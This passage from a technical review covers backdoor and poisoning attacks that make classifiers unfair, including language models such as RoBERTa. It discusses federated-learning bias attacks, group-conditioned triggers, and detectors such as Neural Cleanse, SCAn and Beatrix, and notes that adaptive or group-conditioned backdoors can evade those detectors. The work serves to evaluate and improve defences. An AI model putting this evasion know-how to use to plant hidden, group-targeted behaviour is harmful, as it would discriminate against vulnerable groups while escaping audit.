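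Gao and colleagues report that the attack also succeeded against trimmed mean, trimmed median and Krum. They present these results as charts and don't state the size of the gaps in the text. Krum can help an attacker because it keeps only one update, and if that update is the attacker's, no honest client contributes to the round. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that honest clients may reverse the damage if training continues after the attack.

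### A wider test of robust averaging

*Fairness-Constrained Optimization Attack in Federated Learning* (Kasyap, Fang and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest published numbers. Its malicious clients train for both accuracy and unfairness, again without a trigger. The table shows results for ten clients on the Adult income dataset, with the data divided at random. FairFed and FairTrade are fairness methods, and "gap" means the statistical parity difference. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

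| Rule | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, two attackers | Gap, no attack | Gap, one attacker | Gap, two attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 70.8 | 71.3 | 37.1 | 44.3 | 49.8 |
| Krum | 67.0 | 71.7 | 26.7 | 38.3 | 38.9 |
| Multi-Krum | 69.6 | 72.4 | 35.3 | 38.4 | 39.0 |
| Median | 72.4 | 72.1 | 38.7 | 40.8 | 42.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 71.7 | 71.7 | 37.5 | 41.4 | 43.2 |
| FairFed | 70.8 | 71.4 | 36.8 | 44.2 | 49.8 |
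| FairTrade | 70.8 | 69.7 | 2.0 | 4.9 | 8.4 |

Kasyap and colleagues write that robust averaging could not detect the attack, but it did reduce the effect. Two attackers added 12.7 points to the fairness gap under plain averaging, 5.7 under trimmed mean and fewer than 4 under the median and Multi-Krum. FairFed, which gives less weight to clients whose fairness differs from the overall level, offered no protection. Kasyap and colleagues say that this weighting was designed for uneven data. FairTrade kept the gap smallest by far.

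The paper's headline claim, that the attack increased bias by "up to 90%", comes from a gap that grew from 0.1 to 1.0 points. Kasyap and colleagues divided the increase by the final value, so their percentages cannot exceed 100.

They also divided the data by personal attributes, so that clients differed. With two attackers, the gap reached 95 to 99 points under every rule except FairTrade. But accuracy fell from 71–76% to about 50%, a drop that any server with a small test set would detect. FairTrade's gap was 8.5 points, at an accuracy of 57.8%. In *GuardFed*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) warn that a model that barely works can look fair because it performs about equally badly for everyone.

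Kasyap and colleagues also reran EAB-FL. On Adult with plain averaging, they measured a gap of 37.1 points both with and without the attack, whereas Meerza and Liu had reported an increase from 27 to 44. The rerun had one attacker among ten clients and divided the data randomly, while the original had twice the share of attackers and divided it unevenly. Kasyap and colleagues were promoting a rival attack, but the difference suggests that EAB-FL's strength depends heavily on the set-up.

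### When the defence excludes honest clients

Robust averaging can't distinguish a malicious update from an honest but unusual one. For example, nine hospitals might train a skin model together, with two of them treating mostly dark-skinned patients. To recognise disease on dark skin, those two need to increase a parameter by 1.0, while the others need no change. The plain average is 0.22, so the model learns a little from the two hospitals. The median is 0, and so is the trimmed mean if the server drops the two highest and two lowest values. The results would be the same if two attackers sent those values. A size limit is gentler because it shrinks an unusual update but still counts it.

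Wang and colleagues warn that filters against backdoors also remove honest users with diverse data. Rance and Svoboda make the same point about defences that remove updates far from the average. Krum excludes the most users because it uses only one update.

With uneven data and no attacker, *Fed-Credit* (2024) reports about 96% accuracy on handwritten digits for plain averaging, the median and trimmed mean, but 93.08% for Multi-Krum, 85.30% for Krum and 72.26% for FLTrust. These are overall figures, so they don't show whose accuracy fell.

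Li and colleagues measured the effect on groups using COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether offenders will reoffend, and compared African-American people with everyone else. In their attack, 20% of the clients swapped the recorded race in their data. The table shows the gap in true positives between the two groups, in percentage points.

| Rule | Similar clients, no attack | Uneven clients, no attack | Uneven clients, race labels swapped |
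|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 11.8 | 15.2 | 40.9 |
| Median | 12.7 | 19.4 | 13.9 |
| FLTrust | 10.3 | 20.0 | 19.6 |
| FairFed | 8.1 | 6.6 | 33.0 |
| GuardFed | 4.4 | 4.7 | 0.4 |

When clients had similar data, the median and FLTrust produced about the same gap as plain averaging. With uneven data, they widened the gap by 4 to 5 points even without an attack. Under attack, the same two rules prevented most of the damage, so when data is uneven, the server's operator has to weigh a small, constant increase in the gap against protection that may never be needed.

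The size of that effect is uncertain. The median's gap was 5.5 points smaller with attackers than without them. An attack on fairness should not make a model fairer, so differences of about 5 points may be chance. Kasyap and colleagues found a smaller effect in the same direction when clients' data differed by attribute: without attackers, Krum, Multi-Krum, the median and trimmed mean all had gaps 1.4 to 2.5 points wider than plain averaging. But when the data was divided randomly, Krum's gap was 10 points narrower than plain averaging's.

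### Scoring each client's fairness

A server can also check for unfairness directly. GuardFed, Li and colleagues' own defence, requires the server to hold clean data equal to 1% of the training set, which it expands with synthetic records. It gives each client a trust score:

$$\text{Trust}_k = \text{Dev}_k \cdot e^{-\tau\,\text{Fair}_k}$$

$\text{Dev}_k$ measures how closely the client's update agrees with one trained on the server's data. $\text{Fair}_k$ is the gap in true positives between groups when the client's model is run on the same data, and $\tau$ sets how heavily unfairness counts. The server ignores clients whose score is too low. This defence worked best in Li and colleagues' tests, but the server must have representative data with group labels, which federated learning normally avoids collecting.

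Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues (2026), in *Fairis*, instead have each client report its own gap, $F_k$, between 0 and 1. The server turns the reports into weights:

$$\omega_k = \frac{\eta - F_k}{\sum_j (\eta - F_j)}, \qquad \eta > 1$$

No client gets a weight of zero, so honest clients with unusual data keep some influence. With $\eta = 1.01$ and three clients that report gaps of 0.85, 0.22 and 0.22, the most biased client gets 9% of the weight instead of a third. But if that client lies and reports 0, it gets 39%. Trivedi and colleagues assume that clients report honestly, and say that otherwise each client would have to prove it calculated its score correctly. They also found that the method gives no protection when the honest clients are already unfair. They did not compare it with FairTrade, which they call the strongest published baseline.

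Fairis and GuardFed both measure fairness on ordinary data, so, like fairness audits, they would probably miss a group-conditioned trigger. A client that planted one could report its clean bias truthfully and still get nearly full weight from Fairis, and its GuardFed fairness score would look normal. Comparing updates may not help much, because honest training doesn't oppose the behaviour that an ordinary backdoor adds, whereas an always-on attack has to compete with honest clients, as Rance and Svoboda explain. The attacker's main difficulty would be keeping the backdoor from being diluted when it is averaged with many honest updates. The model must also learn to apply the trigger to only one group.

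## Does searching group by group help?

Trigger inversion tends to miss a group-conditioned trigger because the defender's sample mixes the target group with everyone else. A natural fix is to search one group at a time. TrojFair and BadFair each tested this once by modifying an existing detector. The modified detector did about as well as guessing on images and may have done slightly better on text, but each result comes from only 20 models.

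### How the modified search works

Neural Cleanse normally runs one search per class, while the modified version runs one for each combination of class and group. For the FairFace classifier, the defender would search for the smallest patch that makes the model label photographs of women as children under ten, then do the same for photographs of men, and repeat both searches for each of the other age classes.

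Within the target group, the trigger works almost like an ordinary backdoor trigger. In the skin-image case, it changes the model's prediction for about 94% of the group's images, compared with 53% of an evenly mixed sample. For text, BadFair's trigger should flip the classification of about 18 of 20 toxic comments about Jewish people.

The match is still imperfect because, even within their target groups, Zheng and colleagues' triggers fall short of the 99% success rate that Neural Cleanse requires. A defender who searches the right group would therefore still get a somewhat inflated mask, unless they accept a lower rate such as 85%.

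### What the two tests found

Zheng and colleagues assumed that the defender knows which attribute is sensitive, such as gender, but not which group the attacker chose. They ran the modified Neural Cleanse on 10 clean and 10 backdoored ResNet-18 models per dataset. Xue and colleagues modified PICCOLO in the same way and ran it on 10 clean and 10 backdoored RoBERTa models trained on the Jigsaw comments. The table gives Wilson intervals calculated from the counts.

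| Detector and dataset | Backdoored models caught (of 10) | Clean models flagged (of 10) | Detection accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse, FairFace | 6 | 6 | 50% | 30–70% |
| Neural Cleanse, Fitzpatrick17k | 8 | 6 | 60% | 39–78% |
| Neural Cleanse, ISIC | 7 | 7 | 50% | 30–70% |
| PICCOLO, Jigsaw | not reported | not reported | 70% | 48–85% |

Across the three image datasets, the detector flagged 21 of the 30 backdoored models (6 to 8 of 10 in each dataset), but it also flagged 19 of the 30 clean ones. Flagging 40 of the 60 models at random would have caught 20 backdoored models on average. The detector's hit rate (70%) was about 7 percentage points higher than its false alarm rate (63%), with a margin of error of about 24 points.

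The PICCOLO result is harder to interpret. Fourteen correct verdicts out of 20 could mean that it caught four backdoors with no false alarms, or all ten with six false alarms, a difference that would matter a lot to a defender. Coin tossing would get at least 14 right about 6% of the time. The unmodified PICCOLO scored 54% on 100 models, so the modification may have helped, but the 16-point difference could be due to chance with samples this small.

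Neither test included an ordinary backdoor. This omission matters most for FairFace, which has few classes for the outlier test. Zheng and colleagues also don't say which masks they compared with one another. Their result could be due to the group condition, the small number of classes or the way they adapted the method.

### More searches, more false alarms

Each additional search is another chance to flag a clean model. When Tang and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on traffic-sign models, it flagged 5.4% of the clean classes. The table shows how false alarms would add up over several searches if each had this error rate and the errors were independent.

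| Classifier | Classes | Groups | Searches | Chance of flagging a clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace, no groups | 5 | – | 5 | 24% |
| FairFace, by gender | 5 | 2 | 10 | 43% |
| ISIC, no groups | 8 | – | 8 | 36% |
| ISIC, by age band | 8 | 5 | 40 | 89% |
| ISIC, by age band, gender and two skin tones | 8 | 20 | 160 | over 99.9% |

The observed rates of 60% for FairFace and 70% for ISIC are compatible with this rough calculation. A stricter threshold would help. To keep the chance of a false alarm at 5% over 40 searches, each search could raise one only 0.13% of the time. If the mask sizes of clean classes followed a normal distribution, raising the threshold from 2 to about 3 would achieve this. The ordinary backdoors in the original Neural Cleanse tests all scored above 3, so a defender might not miss many more backdoors with the higher threshold. Zheng and colleagues don't report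 trying one.

Splitting by group also helps with classifiers that have very few classes. With two classes, the outlier test can never flag either one, but splitting each class into two groups gives four masks to compare. If their sizes were 20, 70, 75 and 80, the smallest would score 7.08 and the defender would find the backdoor.

But the masks can also differ because of ordinary bias. Suppose one group is a little easier to move into one class in a clean model, giving mask sizes of 50, 70, 75 and 80. The smallest mask then scores 3.04, a false alarm even at the stricter threshold. Such differences are plausible in the ISIC models, where accuracy differed by 13 points between age groups before the attack.

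Sample size can have the same effect. If a hospital has 200 clean images and the group makes up 5% of them, the search has to move only ten images. Moving those ten may take a smaller patch than moving the other 190, which would make the small group look suspicious in every class. The defender can avoid this by using the same number of images for each group, but every search would then be based on only ten images.

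The computing time is easier to manage. Searching two groups separately would double the 5.2 hours that Neural Cleanse took on the 1,283-person face model. Searching every pair of source and target classes, the proposed repair for source-specific backdoors, would take about 278 days at the same speed. Tang and colleagues point out that this computation grows with the square of the number of classes.

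### Which groups should the defender search?

The defender also needs group labels for the clean images and must divide people into groups in roughly the same way as the attacker. Xue and colleagues list this as a limitation of their modified PICCOLO, which depends on someone identifying the sensitive attribute correctly.

Searching by the right attribute may still fail if the defender and attacker divide the groups differently. In the skin-image case, a defender might reasonably count type 4 as dark skin, although the attacker's target group excluded it. If half of the defender's "dark" group were type 4, and the trigger affected those patients as little as it affects the rest of the non-target group, it would work on only about 53% of the images, no better than in an evenly mixed sample.

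The keywords that Xue and colleagues used to pick out AgNews articles about Asia include "Red Square", which is in Moscow, and "G20 Summit". No defender would arrive at exactly this list, but a search restricted to articles about Asian countries would probably still cover most of the target group, so a rough match may be good enough.

Searching group by group is harder when an attacker can target combinations of attributes. With five yes-or-no attributes, an attacker could target any of 242 groups, because they can require, exclude or ignore each attribute, and one of the 243 combinations is everyone. For an eight-class model, that would mean 1,936 searches, many on groups with hardly any images. An attacker could also pick a cluster of similar people that matches no recorded attribute.

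### SCAn: looking for two populations in one class

A defender who has the poisoned data can test whether a class contains two different populations instead of guessing the group. SCAn, the detector that Tang and colleagues designed for source-specific backdoors, is based on this idea.

SCAn treats an image's representation $r$, the numbers that a late layer produces for it, as the sum of two parts:

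$$r = \mu_t + \varepsilon$$

The identity $\mu_t$ is the same for every member of class $t$. The variation $\varepsilon$ covers such things as lighting, pose or facial expression, and SCAn assumes that it follows the same distribution in every class. The defender estimates that distribution from a small clean dataset, then tries to split each class into two subgroups, each with its own identity. A score measures how much better two identities fit than one:

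$$J_t=\sum_{r}\Big[(r-\mu_t)^{\top}S_\varepsilon^{-1}(r-\mu_t)-(r-\mu_{j(r)})^{\top}S_\varepsilon^{-1}(r-\mu_{j(r)})\Big]$$

$S_\varepsilon$ is the covariance matrix of the variation, which measures how much the representations normally spread in each direction, and $\mu_{j(r)}$ is the identity, or centre, of the subgroup that contains $r$. The first term is the example's squared distance from the single centre, and the second is its squared distance from its subgroup's centre, both adjusted for normal spread. Using a second centre improves the fit a lot for a poisoned class but only a little for a clean one. SCAn rescales the scores and flags outlying classes with a test like Neural Cleanse's, using a threshold of 7.39.

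Activation clustering also splits each class in two, but it analyses each class alone. SCAn has the advantage of learning from all the classes which differences are normal. With thresholds set to catch 95% of source-specific backdoors, SCAn wrongly flagged 0.15% of clean traffic-sign classes and no clean CIFAR-10 classes, far fewer than activation clustering did. Tang and colleagues found that SCAn also worked when the clean data amounted to only 0.3% of the dataset, or when up to 17% of the supposedly clean images in each class were poisoned.

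They didn't test SCAn on a fairness-targeted backdoor, and neither Zheng and colleagues nor Xue and colleagues report running it on theirs. There are reasons to doubt that it would do as well:

- Its main tests used poisoned images from one source class, which share one identity. Group-conditioned poison can come from every class except the target, so the poisoned subgroup may contain several identities.
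- A clean class may itself contain two populations, such as light and dark skin. SCAn was the detector that found face classes with both baby and adult photographs somewhat suspicious.
- The final outlier test compares classes, so it can't work with two. For a dog-or-fish classifier, Tang and colleagues compared the two raw scores directly.

SCAn also needs triggered examples, which a hospital with a downloaded model would have to collect while using it. Tang and colleagues estimate that SCAn needs about 50 such examples before it can reliably detect more, and by then the model could have misdiagnosed dozens of patients.

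### Beatrix: comparing patterns of activity

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, designed a detector for a different problem, dynamic backdoors, whose triggers change from image to image, but it looks for differences that SCAn can miss. SCAn assumes that clean and poisoned examples have different centres but the same spread, and that their features are normally distributed. In a dynamic backdoor the centres can nearly coincide, and Ma and colleagues found that about 60% of the features they tested were not normally distributed.

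Beatrix records which parts of a layer are active together. If $v$ is a matrix with one row for each channel (a set of neurons that responds to one kind of feature), the Gram matrix of order $p$ is

$$G^p=\big(v^p\,(v^p)^{\top}\big)^{1/p}$$

Each entry is large when two channels are strongly active in the same places, and higher orders give more weight to the strongest activity. For each class, the defender calculates the normal range of every entry from clean images. An input is suspicious if many of its entries fall far outside the range for the class the model assigned to it.

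On 43 traffic-sign models with dynamic backdoors, Beatrix's published rates correspond to finding 41 of the 43 target classes with six false alarms. SCAn found 19 with 41 false alarms. Beatrix needed about 30 clean images per class, but eight were enough in one test. It can check inputs as they arrive, so a hospital with access to a downloaded model's activations could use it.

Because Beatrix compares an input with clean examples of one class, it also works with two classes. Ma and colleagues tested it on toxic comment classification, the kind of task that BadFair attacks. At a 5% false alarm rate, it caught 89.8% of comments whose trigger was a few look-alike characters and 75.2% of those whose trigger was a generated sentence. Neither backdoor was tied to a demographic group.

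Beatrix's main experiments do not cover source-specific triggers either, so we can only guess how well it would work against a group-conditioned one. It might detect such a trigger, because the model must process the target group's triggered inputs differently, but an attacker who controls training can hide much of that difference. In an adaptive attack on CIFAR-10, the detection rate at 1% false alarms fell from 87.2% to 51.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 92.7% to 89.8%. Ma and colleagues understate the drop in detection when they call it slight.

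False alarms might also fall unevenly across groups. If few of the clean malignant images show dark skin, clean images of dark-skinned patients could lie outside the normal range. A detector with a 5% false alarm rate could in principle flag every patient in a group that makes up 5% of the total, while its overall rate still looked acceptable.

### What a better test would measure

A test that isolates the group condition needs several kinds of model, all trained on the same data with the same trigger:

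| Models | How the trigger appears in training | What the result would show |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | not at all | how often the detector raises false alarms |
| Ordinary backdoor | on all groups, with the target label | whether the detector suits the task at all |
| One-group poisoning | on the target group only, with the target label | whether the choice of poisoned examples matters |
| Group-conditioned backdoor | as above, plus cover samples | whether the group condition hides the backdoor |

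The tester would run each detector without groups, with the attacker's exact groups, and with plausible but wrong groups. Comparing the last two would show how much worse detection gets when a defender guesses the groups wrong. Publishing the detector's scores as well as its verdicts would also let others see whether a different threshold would have worked.

The tasks need enough classes to give an outlier test a fair trial. Fitzpatrick17k would have enough if the classifier had to name the skin condition, though many conditions may have too few images of dark skin. The target group's size should also vary, for example from 50% down to 5%, because trigger inversion is likely to get harder as the group shrinks.

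For removal methods, each table should give attack success rate, clean accuracy and triggered accuracy for the target and non-target groups separately, before and after the defence. The clean models should go through the same defence, to show whether it harms a group when there is no backdoor. Abad and colleagues recommend reporting results on clean models for all defences, along with running time on the same hardware. They also recommend choosing varied datasets, models and attacks rather than just adding more, and testing against an attacker who knows the defence.

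With 50 models of each kind, the margin of error for a detection rate would be at most 14 percentage points. Xue and colleagues took about 0.9 hours to train one RoBERTa model on the four-class AgNews dataset, so training 200 models would take about 180 hours on one graphics card. Each set of models should vary the trigger, the target group and the target class, because testing 50 copies of one attack would give little evidence about how well a defence detects others.

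People other than the attack's designers should run the test, though they may not need to build the backdoors themselves. Ma and colleagues tested Beatrix on backdoored models that two other teams had published with their attacks. If the teams behind TrojFair and BadFair released their trained models, with matching clean ones, the designers of SCAn, Beatrix or any other detector could scan them without retraining anything.
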